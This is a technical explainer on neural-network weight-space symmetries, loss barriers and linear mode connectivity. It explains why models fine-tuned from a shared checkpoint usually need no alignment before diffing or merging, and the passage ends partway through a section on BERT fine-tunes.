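# Why models fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint usually need no symmetry alignment

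## What is symmetry alignment, and which comparisons need it?

Symmetry alignment rearranges the internal parts of one neural network to match those of another, without changing what the rearranged network computes. Researchers do this before comparing or merging the two networks. Networks trained separately from scratch generally need this step. Much of the practical work on comparing and merging language models relies on the fact that models with a shared starting point generally do not need it.

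A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input passes through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. These results are the network's activations for that input. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers of language models usually produce one checkpoint at great expense by training on general text (pretraining), then train it further on far less data (fine-tuning), for instance to follow instructions. Two models fine-tuned separately from the same checkpoint are sibling fine-tunes.

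Model diffing means comparing the internals of two models to find what training changed. Researchers can subtract one model's weights from the other's, or run the same text through both and subtract the activations. They can also compare features, which are directions in activation space that seem to carry a recognisable piece of content. Each method compares a given position in one model, such as position 17, with the same position in the other, so the result is meaningful only if that position does the same job in both.

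### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show how this goes wrong. Let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and take

f(x) = 3·relu(x) + 1·relu(−x).

The input weights of the two hidden neurons are (1, −1) and their output weights are (3, 1), so f(2) = 6 and f(−2) = 2. Listing the same two neurons in the opposite order changes the input weights to (−1, 1) and the output weights to (1, 3). The sum still contains the same two terms, so f is unchanged for every x.

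Subtracting the second version's weights from the first's gives (2, −2) for the inputs and (2, −2) for the outputs, as if training had changed every weight in the network. The hidden activations also differ. At x = 2, they are (2, 0) in one version and (0, 2) in the other. A network's basis is the set of coordinates in which its activations are expressed. These two versions have a basis mismatch, meaning that the same content is in different coordinates, so a direct comparison shows a difference that has no effect on behaviour.

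Averaging the two versions gives a network with input weights (0, 0) and output weights (2, 2). This network outputs zero for every x, even though both versions compute f exactly.

A change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged, such as this swap, is a weight-space symmetry. Rescaling is another symmetry, since doubling the first neuron's input weight to 2 and halving its output weight to 1.5 also preserves f. In a larger network, reordering a hidden layer by a permutation matrix P replaces the incoming weights W₁ and biases b₁ with PW₁ and Pb₁, and the outgoing weights W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of such reorderings at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a three-layer network of width 512. The random seed alone determines which of these equivalent arrangements a training run reaches, so two runs with different seeds have practically no chance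 of reaching the same one.

### The symmetries of a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind present language models, has more symmetries than the small network above. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it carries a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information between tokens. An MLP layer is a network like the example above, but much wider. A normalisation step rescales the residual vector before each layer reads it. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives formulas for the whole family of symmetries.

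MLP neurons can stand in any order, as in the example. So can attention heads, because the layer simply adds up their outputs.

Whether an MLP neuron can also be rescaled without changing the network's output depends on its nonlinearity. Rescaling works for ReLU because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c. GELU, which many transformers use instead, lacks this property, so *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) leaves GELU layers out of its list of exact rescalings. Gated MLPs, used in Llama-style models, multiply two branches together but apply the nonlinearity to only one. The other branch can be scaled by any nonzero factor if the output weights are divided by the same factor.

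An attention head has two pairs of matrices. The query and key matrices W_Q and W_K determine how strongly one token attends to another, and only their product W_Q·W_Kᵀ matters. Replacing them with W_Q·M and W_K·M⁻ᵀ leaves that product unchanged for any invertible matrix M. The value and output matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head then copies across, and they can likewise be replaced with W_V·M and M⁻¹·W_O. Rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order by rotating queries and keys through position-dependent angles, restricts the choice of M for the query-key pair. If M is a rotation, it must commute with the position-dependent rotations, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that this leaves only independent rotations within two-dimensional planes. Scaling a whole head's queries up and its keys down still works, according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), and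 rotary encoding doesn't restrict the value-output pair.

The last symmetry is a rotation or reflection of the whole residual stream. RMSNorm, the normalisation in many current models, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotations and reflections don't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm(XG) = RMSNorm(X)G for any rotation or reflection G. The model's outputs therefore stay the same if G is applied to the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, and its inverse to the input of every matrix that reads from it. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share a single G, because they all add to or read from the same vector.

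There is a catch in how developers store these models. After normalising, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. The rotation becomes exact only after one folds the gains γ into the next weight matrix W:

RMSNorm_γ(X)·W = RMSNorm₀(X)·Diag(γ)·W,

where RMSNorm₀ has no gains. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that with distinct gains left in place, the only rotations or reflections that survive are reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips. In five public checkpoints Sweeney found no two coordinates whose gains matched across all the normalisation layers, so the condition holds in practice. LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the mean, is stricter. It permits reorderings but only one sign flip, applied to every coordinate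 at once.

| Symmetry | Exact when | Activations that move |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering MLP neurons | always | MLP neurons |
| Reordering attention heads | always in standard multi-head attention | everything indexed by head |
| Rescaling an MLP neuron | relu or gated MLPs; not GELU | that neuron |
| Invertible change, query-key pair | always, but rotary encoding permits far fewer | queries and keys |
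| Invertible change, value-output pair | always | values |
| Rotation of the residual stream | gains folded in; otherwise only reorderings and sign flips | residual stream |

### Which comparisons are at risk

Every symmetry in the table changes the weights, so all six affect weight subtraction and weight averaging. Activation subtraction is affected only by the symmetries that act where the activations are measured. Shuffling one model's MLP neurons doesn't change its residual stream, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change the MLP activations, queries, keys or values. Only one of the six symmetries therefore affects the subtraction of residual-stream activations.

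Feature directions follow the same rule, since changing the coordinates of the residual stream changes the coordinates of every direction in it. Sweeney tested this with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. After the residual coordinates of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, were relabelled, vectors transformed to match had the same effect to within 0.00003, even though the old and new vectors shared almost none of their ten largest coordinates. Dictionaries of features, such as those that sparse autoencoders learn, also number their features in an arbitrary order that is independent of the model's symmetries.

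Some comparisons need no alignment because they don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity score, measures whether two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar, and rotation does not change the score. Other measures depend on coordinates in ways that are easy to miss. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested a standard procedure that decides how many principal components of a set of activations to keep by comparing the data with a copy shuffled coordinate by coordinate. Karasan changed the hidden coordinates of five language models without changing their outputs, then used the procedure to judge whether a retrieved passage contained the evidence for an answer. The change of coordinates reversed the verdict in a median of 26% of cases, whereas rerunning the procedure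 with a new random seed and the same coordinates reversed none of 1,200 verdicts.

### The loss barrier

To test whether two sets of weights are compatible, researchers usually walk along the straight line between them and watch the loss. For models with weights A and B and loss L, the loss barrier is

B(A, B) = max over λ in [0, 1] of { L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − [λL(A) + (1 − λ)L(B)] }.

The first term is the loss of the blended model. The bracket is what the loss would be if it changed linearly from one model to the other. When the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity (LMC). Some papers instead subtract the plain average of the two models' losses, which gives the same result when those losses are equal.

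In the two-neuron example, suppose the data consist of x = 1 and x = −1 with targets 3 and 1, and the loss is the mean squared error. Both versions of the network have a loss of zero. Their midpoint outputs 0 for both inputs, so its loss is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the highest on the line between them. The two networks therefore have a barrier of 5 even though they compute the same function, because their neurons are in a different order.

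### Weight matching and Git Re-Basin

Weight matching finds the reordering and undoes it by pairing each neuron in one model with a neuron in the other. It computes the squared distance between the weights of every possible pair, then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total. This is the linear assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve exactly. In the example, each neuron has two numbers, an input weight and an output weight. Pairing (1, 3) with (−1, 1) and (−1, 1) with (1, 3) gives a total squared distance of 16, while pairing each neuron with its identical copy gives 0.

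In a deep network, reordering one layer's neurons also changes how the next layer's weights compare, so the layers can't be matched independently. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that matching them jointly is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. Their method solves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. It needs no data and finishes in seconds to minutes. They also tried pairing neurons whose activations agree on the same inputs, and a slower method that learns the permutation from the loss.

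Git Re-Basin was the first paper to demonstrate a zero barrier between independently trained ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. This supported an earlier conjecture by Rahim Entezari and colleagues that ordinary training runs all end up in a single low-loss region once one accounts for permutations. However, the barrier disappeared only when the ResNets were much wider than usual, and on the larger ImageNet dataset matching lowered it by only 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed artificial solutions that no permutation can connect, so LMC depends on how people train networks and is not a property of every good solution.

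Later work found that two networks remain far apart in weight space even after permutation matching. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) reports that matching reduced the distance between them by about 7% for the larger image networks and by 18 to 20% for small ones. The leading singular vectors of a weight matrix are the directions in which it acts most strongly. The permutation mainly aligns these vectors, and most of the remaining weights still differ.

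A low barrier alone doesn't prove that two models share coordinates, meaning that each neuron matches the one in the same position in the other model. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged very wide independent networks without aligning them. Once they rescaled the output probabilities, the barrier was 0.087 for a ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, lower than the 0.173 they obtained with weight matching. Randomly shuffling the neurons beforehand did little harm. Their explanation is that in a wide enough network, each model's weights nearly cancel the other model's activations, so the merged network runs both computations side by side and behaves like an ensemble that adds two separate predictions. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, obtained the same effect at smaller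 widths by searching for permutations that keep the two models from interfering with each other. These experiments used simple image datasets, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to language models.

### Independently trained transformers today

Permutations alone were not enough for transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) added the rotation of the residual stream and matched heads by their query-key and value-output products, which invertible changes inside a head do not affect. The method starts with an alignment found by weight matching, then adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss of blended models near the midpoint. On six-layer vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the barrier from 1.69 to zero, while restricting the residual stream to permutations left it at 0.45. For a pair of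 six-layer GPT-2-style language models, the barrier was 0.41 with the full method and 1.58 with permutations only. Gradient descent barely changed the pairings of neurons and heads that weight matching had found. Nearly all of its gain came from small corrections to the residual rotation.

Li and Shen extended this to models of up to seven billion parameters. They transformed both models to bring them closer together instead of holding one fixed, and they learned the invertible changes inside each head along with the residual rotation and an overall scale. Most of their language-model pairs come from Pythia, a suite of open models trained separately on the original and a deduplicated version of the same text.

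| Independently trained pair | Barrier, unaligned | Barrier, aligned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 6 layers (CIFAR-10) | 1.69 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| GPT-2 style, 6 layers | 4.35 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Hugging Face 1.8B, two different corpora | 7.50 | 0.55 | Li and Shen |
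| OLMo-7B and its twin run | 8.10 | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

On Pythia-1B, weight matching alone gave a barrier of 4.75, slightly worse than no alignment. The symmetries inside the attention heads also mattered. On Pythia-160M, leaving out the value-output changes about doubled the barrier, from 0.18 to 0.37, while leaving out the query-key changes made no difference.

A barrier of 0.18 means that perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is about 20% higher at the worst point than at the ends. For OLMo-7B, it is more than four times as high. Even the good results probably overstate the method's success somewhat, since Li and Shen used WikiText both to learn the alignment and to measure the barrier. One tenth of the way along the Pythia-6.9B line, perplexity falls to 9.7, well below the 13 at either end, which suggests that the procedure partly tuned the blended models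 to that dataset. Other tasks show a larger loss. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scores 83.9%, the unaligned blend 35.5% and the aligned blend 64.4%. Aligning the largest pairs took about a day on four graphics processors.

Sibling fine-tunes usually connect in a straight line without any alignment. An experiment by Sweeney illustrates what could happen if they did need it. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, one on news articles and the other on Yelp reviews. The plain average of the two sorted news articles by topic with 91% accuracy. Sweeney then reordered the residual coordinates of one copy and flipped some of their signs, which did not change that copy's behaviour, and averaged the two again. Accuracy fell to 27%, close to guessing among the four topics. Fitting a permutation without the signs left accuracy at 25%,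 and fitting both restored it to 91%.

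## Why does fine-tuning leave neurons and directions where they were?

Sweeney deliberately misaligned two sibling fine-tunes. Two arguments explain why fine-tuning rarely does this by itself. Reordering neurons would require the weights to move a long way, and the gradient never points along a continuous symmetry such as rescaling. Both arguments assume conditions that real training only partly meets, so the rest of the case depends on experiments.

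### Reorderings are far away

Let θ be the checkpoint's weights, written as one long vector, and let Pθ be the same weights with some hidden neurons reordered. Fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ′. Suppose it moves them by less than half the distance from θ to Pθ. The triangle inequality then gives

‖θ′ − Pθ‖ ≥ ‖θ − Pθ‖ − ‖θ′ − θ‖ > ½‖θ − Pθ‖ > ‖θ′ − θ‖.

The fine-tuned model is therefore closer to the original checkpoint than to the reordered copy, so weight matching would score no reordering above P.

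In the two-neuron network, the neurons have input and output weights (1, 3) and (−1, 1), and swapping them gives a copy at a distance of 4 from the original. Any fine-tune that moves the weights a distance of less than 2 therefore stays closer to the original than to the swapped copy, so the neurons keep their order. For example, if fine-tuning changes the weights to (1.1, 3.2) and (−0.9, 0.9), the squared distance to the original is 0.07 without a swap and 17.27 with one.

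If two siblings move distances p and q from the checkpoint, they are at most p + q apart. Reordering one of them leaves them at least ‖θ − Pθ‖ − p − q apart. They therefore match better without reordering whenever p + q is less than half of ‖θ − Pθ‖.

This rule is stricter than it needs to be, because it counts movement anywhere in the network against a swap of just two neurons. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, writes weight matching as maximising the inner product of the two models' weights, which is equivalent to minimising their distance. For a swap of neurons i and j in one layer, with the other layers held fixed, expanding the squares gives an exact condition:

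swapped cost − unswapped cost = 2(aᵢ − aⱼ)·(bᵢ − bⱼ).

Here aᵢ contains all the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i in the first model, and bᵢ contains those in the second. Swapping two neurons improves the match only if this product is negative, meaning the difference between their weights has turned by more than 90 degrees from one model to the other. In the example, the product is (2, 2)·(2, 2.3) = 8.6, and twice that is 17.2, the gap between 17.27 and 0.07.

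In a wide layer, the weight vectors of unrelated neurons are usually close to perpendicular. If two neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of length r, swapping them gives a pair that is 2r away from the original. Fine-tuning would have to move the original pair by at least r, the full length of one neuron's weights, before the swapped pair could be a closer match.

Near-duplicate neurons are an exception. If two neurons have weights (1, 3) and (1.02, 2.98), their swapped copy is only 0.04 away in weight space, so even light fine-tuning could make the swap the better match. But a wrong match barely changes the output. Averaging the correctly ordered network with its swapped copy gives two neurons that each have weights (1.01, 2.99), and their combined output for positive x is 6.0398x instead of 6.0396x.

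The same reasoning applies to attention heads and to the coordinates of the residual stream. Flipping the sign of a residual coordinate moves its weights from w to −w, a distance of 2‖w‖, so fine-tuning would have to move them by at least ‖w‖ before the flipped version matched better. This covers the residual stream of many current models as developers store them, because Sweeney proved that when the RMSNorm gains are distinct, the only remaining symmetries are reorderings and sign flips.

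This purely geometric argument shows that neuron 17 in one model is the best match for neuron 17 in the other, but a small change in weights can still change what a neuron responds to.

### The gradient never points along a continuous symmetry

Distance gives no protection against rescaling or against the invertible changes inside attention heads, because these can be as small as one likes. A different argument applies to them. Let g(t) be a family of such changes, where g(0) does nothing and larger values of t change the weights more. The loss is the same for all of them, so L(g(t)θ) = L(θ). Differentiating both sides at t = 0 gives

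∇L(θ)·v(θ) = 0,

where v(θ) is the direction in which the symmetry starts to move the weights. Gradient descent moves against ∇L, so its step has no component along v.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, show that this often gives a quantity that stays constant throughout training. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights a and outgoing weights b. Rescaling multiplies a by eᵗ and b by e⁻ᵗ, so its direction is v = (a, −b). The gradient must therefore satisfy a·∇ₐL = b·∇ᵦL, where ∇ₐL and ∇ᵦL are its parts for the incoming and outgoing weights. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, it follows that

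d/dt (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²) = −2(a·∇ₐL − b·∇ᵦL) = 0.

The first neuron in the example has the value 1² − 3² = −8. Doubling its input weight and halving its output weight would change the value to 2² − 1.5² = 1.75, so gradient flow can't make this change, whatever the training data. It can't swap the two neurons either, because that would change the first neuron's value from −8 to 0 and the second's from 0 to −8.

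The fine-tune in the example breaks this rule. Its first neuron has the value 1.1² − 3.2² = −9.03, so pure gradient flow could not have produced this fine-tune, although real training could.

*Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) identifies which parts of a transformer have such constants. MLP layers with the smooth nonlinearities GELU or SiLU have none. SwiGLU layers, a common type of gated MLP, have one per neuron: the squared length of its outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights in the branch without the nonlinearity. An attention head without rotary encoding has two matrices of constants, W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K and W_VᵀW_V − W_OW_Oᵀ. Rotary encoding changes the set of constants.

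### Rotations can build up over a long run

Some symmetries have no corresponding constant. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the example of a network that multiplies its input by two 2×2 matrices in turn. This network has four independent continuous symmetries but only three constants. The symmetry without a constant is a rotation of the hidden coordinates between the two matrices.

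The gradient still has no component along that rotation at any moment, but a series of training steps can combine into a net rotation of the weights. Similarly, a car can't move directly sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways into a parking space by going forward and backward with the wheels turned.

This leaves a lot of freedom inside an attention head. If a head is 128 wide, its value-output pair has 128² = 16,384 independent symmetry directions. The matrix W_VᵀW_V − W_OW_Oᵀ is symmetric, so it gives only 8,256 conserved quantities. The other 8,128 directions are rotations, which have no conserved quantities. For small loops in weight space, the net rotation grows with the area enclosed, so halving a loop's diameter cuts the rotation to about a quarter. Short fine-tuning runs should therefore rotate a head very little, but this isn't guaranteed for long runs.

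### How real training drifts

Tanaka and Kunin (2021) point out in *Noether's Learning Dynamics* that the learning dynamics can lack a symmetry that the loss has at every step of training. Several features of ordinary training cause this.

Finite steps are one source of drift in ‖a‖² − ‖b‖². A single gradient descent step with learning rate η changes it by exactly η²(‖∇ₐL‖² − ‖∇ᵦL‖²). Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps roughly halves the total drift, so drift is more of a concern at high learning rates.

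Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also shrinks the difference between ‖a‖² and ‖b‖². Over n steps with learning rate η and decay strength λ, it multiplies the starting difference by about e^(−2ηλn). For a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a decay strength of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, this removes about 2% of the difference. Siblings trained with the same settings lose the same fraction, so this effect moves both away from the checkpoint by the same amount and doesn't separate them.

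Kunin and colleagues note that minibatch noise alone does not push the weights along the symmetry, though it can interact with finite steps. Training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, but the symmetry holds for every batch, so each noisy gradient is also perpendicular to v.

The argument has a more serious gap when the optimiser is Adam or AdamW, as it usually is for language models. Both divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so the step no longer points along the gradient. For the neuron with weights (1, 3), the symmetry makes the gradient on the input weight three times the gradient on the output weight, and gradient descent moves the two weights in that ratio. An idealised Adam moves both by the same amount. If it raises each by 0.1, ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² goes from −8 to −8.40. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative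 or Conservative?*, studied a continuous-time version of Adam and found empirically that two-layer linear networks and attention layers have no constants under it, except when every matrix is a single number.

Some studies have measured this drift. Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image network, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The former constants changed during training almost exactly as predicted from step size and weight decay. Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the attention constants of a language model through a long run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain minibatch method. The constants could stay roughly fixed while the model learned, but for some blocks of weights they held less well as the run went on.

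Both measurements used SGD, and neither tracked the rotations that have no conserved quantity. How far AdamW rotates the basis inside an attention head during fine-tuning appears to be an open question. Such a rotation would affect comparisons of value vectors or of value and output weights, but not comparisons of the residual stream.

LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, introduces a symmetry that the original model lacks. It freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction AB, the product of two thin matrices. Like a head's value and output matrices, A and B can change without changing their product. Under gradient flow, AᵀA − BBᵀ stays constant, so the trained factors still depend on their random starting values. Two LoRA siblings that started from different random factors can therefore have a basis mismatch between their factors, which comparing the products AB avoids.

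### When training settles into a basin

The derivations are little help in predicting whether two siblings will have a loss barrier between them, but researchers have tested this experimentally. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image network for k steps, then finished training two copies of it, each with its own random data order and image distortions. They measured the error along the straight line between the finished copies and counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders.

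When the copies split at step 0, only a small network for handwritten digits passed. In the larger networks, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, so sharing initial weights is not enough. After a modest amount of shared training, all of them passed:

| Network and dataset | Copies connect if they split from | Share of training | Test error at split | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
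| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | about 24% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | about 22% |

Copies that split later also have less time to diverge. To test whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues gave every copy of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the split, with the learning-rate schedule restarted. The results were indistinguishable from those of the original experiment.

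The connected copies were not especially close together. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between them was more than half the distance the network moves over all of training. For ResNet-50, it was about a quarter. The distance also did not change suddenly at the point where the barrier disappeared. So although a small distance between siblings is a good reason to expect their neurons to stay in order, it does not explain why the line between them has no barrier.

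A pretrained language model is much further through its training than these networks were when they split, which is encouraging for comparisons between its fine-tunes. But the experiment is limited evidence about fine-tuning, because both copies continued on the same dataset, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the data. The results in the table are also for test error. On the training data, ResNet-50 needed a later split for the copies to be connected, and Inception-v3's copies were not connected at any split tested.

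### What happens to the basin as pretraining continues

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to language models' weights and measured the models' scores on benchmarks for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores barely changed up to a certain amount of noise and collapsed beyond it. The stable region widened gradually over pretraining and was larger in larger models. For the safety benchmark on Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, a statistical test gave 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight was harmless in more than 90% of random directions.

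This suggests that later checkpoints leave more room for fine-tuning. However, Chen and colleagues use "basin" for a region where benchmark scores survive random noise, not one where straight lines between fine-tuned models meet no barrier. Fine-tuning also doesn't move the model in a random direction. They found that the direction to an official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B was about as harmless as random noise, but scores fell sooner in the direction produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. They also found directions in which a very small move destroyed every ability tested. The flat region appears only in right-or-wrong scores, while the underlying loss changes smoothly.

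Curved paths of low loss often connect separately trained networks, so in principle a run could follow one to a solution with a different arrangement of neurons. A wide basin alone therefore does not explain why training stays in one place. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) offers a reason why such a move is unlikely. The loss stays low along these paths, but the paper found that the curvature rises in the middle, so the valley has steeper sides there. Random training steps keep moving the weights up the sides, and where the sides are steeper, the slope pushes the weights back towards the wider parts of the valley.

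To test this, they placed an image network partway along such a path and trained it while repeatedly projecting it back onto the path. The network moved to the nearer end, even when this slightly increased the loss. Smaller batches and higher learning rates, which make training noisier, sped up this movement, and the effect was stronger with Adam than with plain SGD. They also repeated the splitting experiment of Frankle and colleagues. As the copies shared more training, the loss barrier between them disappeared sooner than the rise in curvature did. These networks were all small image classifiers trained from scratch, so applying the results to language-model fine-tuning is an extrapolation.

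The choice of optimiser also affects where training ends up. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions. In GPT-2 pretraining, the two produced weight matrices with visibly different singular values, the numbers that measure how strongly a matrix acts in each direction. Straight lines between the trained models crossed a substantial loss barrier, though curved paths of low loss connected them. Zhang, Kim and colleagues also proved that, for one very small network, AdamW and Muon reach zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects. These were separate training runs, so they don't show whether two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, one with AdamW and the other with Muon, would move apart in the same way.

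## What happens on the straight line between two fine-tuned models?

The loss usually stays about as low along the line as at its ends, and sometimes dips slightly in the middle. Researchers often take this as a sign that the two models share a basis, meaning that their neurons correspond. That is a reasonable inference for typical fine-tunes, but low loss along the line and a shared basis can each occur without the other. Some BERT models have a loss barrier between them even though their neurons appear to correspond, and some very wide networks have no barrier even though their neurons don't correspond.

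### Fine-tuned image classifiers

The founding result comes from image recognition. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned copies of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on each of four target datasets. Three were DomainNet's photographs, clip art and quick hand drawings of the same 345 kinds of object. The fourth was CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. For each dataset, they compared two fine-tuned copies with each other, and also compared two networks trained from random weights.

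There was no barrier between the fine-tuned copies on any target, and some blends of two copies did slightly better than either copy. The networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them. Starting both scratch runs from the same random weights made the barriers only slightly smaller, which agrees with Frankle and colleagues' result for copies split at step 0.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same batches in the same order, after slightly changing the weights of one. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier between the copies by the end. Pretrained networks tolerated changes that were orders of magnitude larger.

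Neyshabur and colleagues also measured how far apart the models were in weight space:

| Target | Two fine-tunes | Two runs from scratch | Fine-tune and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Hand drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

The fine-tunes moved partly in the same direction. Two siblings that each moved 157 from the checkpoint in unrelated directions would be about 157 × √2 = 222 apart, but the clip-art siblings were only 178 apart. The X-ray siblings were closer to each other than to the checkpoint.

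The X-ray row is further evidence that distance does not explain the barrier. The two scratch runs were only about a quarter further apart than the two fine-tunes, yet there was a barrier between the scratch runs and none between the fine-tunes. Kwok and colleagues likewise found that distance and barrier height were strongly correlated in some settings but not in general.

The low-loss region extends across different kinds of data. Since the three DomainNet sets share the same 345 classes, a model trained on one can be tested on another. Neyshabur and colleagues blended models fine-tuned on different sets and found that accuracy rose in the middle of the line. They concluded that all these fine-tunes lie in one basin. They also extended the lines past the two fine-tuned models and found that both were close to the basin's edge.

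None of this directly tests whether the neurons correspond. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the models' activations using CKA, which ignores rotations. Reordering neurons is a special case of rotation, so two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons have a perfect CKA score. On the X-rays, the score for two fine-tunes fell from 0.82 in an early group of layers to 0.16 in the last group, while pairs trained from scratch scored below 0.05 throughout. The high early score shows that the fine-tunes represent similar information in those layers, but they could hold it in different coordinates. No rotation can remove the difference behind the low late score, so the fine-tunes' last layers evidently differed in more than neuron order, even though the line between the models had no barrier.

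### Fine-tuned language models

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, ran similar tests on T5-base, a text-to-text transformer. One task was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs of full fine-tunes stayed connected when they saw the training data in different orders, when they trained on separate halves of it, and even when the researchers added different random noise to each copy's pretrained weights before fine-tuning.

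Adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a model whose other weights stay frozen, behaved differently. Performance barely dropped on the straight line between two adapters that started from the same random weights but saw the data in a different order, but it dropped a lot when the adapters started from different random weights. Qin and colleagues suggest that training more parameters may make models easier to connect. Another plausible cause is basis mismatch. The frozen model gives the two adapters a shared basis for their inputs and outputs, but the hidden neurons inside each adapter start in an unrelated arrangement, much like those of two networks trained from scratch. Aligning the adapters before blending them would test this, but Qin and colleagues did not try it.

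To find out when pretraining creates this connectivity, they pretrained a RoBERTa-base model and fine-tuned pairs of copies from successive checkpoints. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, an older language model, but was pretrained for longer. After 6,250 pretraining steps, roughly 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT, the drop between full fine-tunes on MNLI had disappeared.

When Qin and colleagues blended models trained on different tasks, each endpoint performed close to chance on the other's task. This is little evidence about the models' internals, since a classifier's output layer, or head, is trained for one set of labels. Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, avoided this problem by fitting a new head to each blended model while keeping its other weights fixed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on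 36 datasets. Blends of two models trained on MNLI had a lower average loss than the models they came from. So did blends of an MNLI model and a model trained on SST-2, a sentiment dataset, when they averaged the loss over a broad group of language tasks.

In 88% of comparisons, a random weighted average of all five MNLI models had a lower loss on MNLI than a fine-tuned model did. So the loss is low throughout the region between the models, not just along the lines joining pairs. Moving outwards past the fine-tuned models quickly raised the loss, as it had for the image classifiers.

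Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence about whether neurons stay in place. They fine-tuned models on 12 datasets with 20 random seeds each and subtracted the pretrained weights from each model. Grouping these weight changes by direction recovered the dataset with 98% accuracy. If different seeds had scrambled the neurons, changes from the same dataset would have pointed in unrelated directions. Some neurons could still have moved, but the grouping would be hard to explain if many had.

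### BERT models with a barrier between them

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found an exception in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They examined 100 copies of BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, which differed only in the random seed that set the order of the training data and the starting weights of the classifier head. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on MNLI, but many pairs had a barrier between them.

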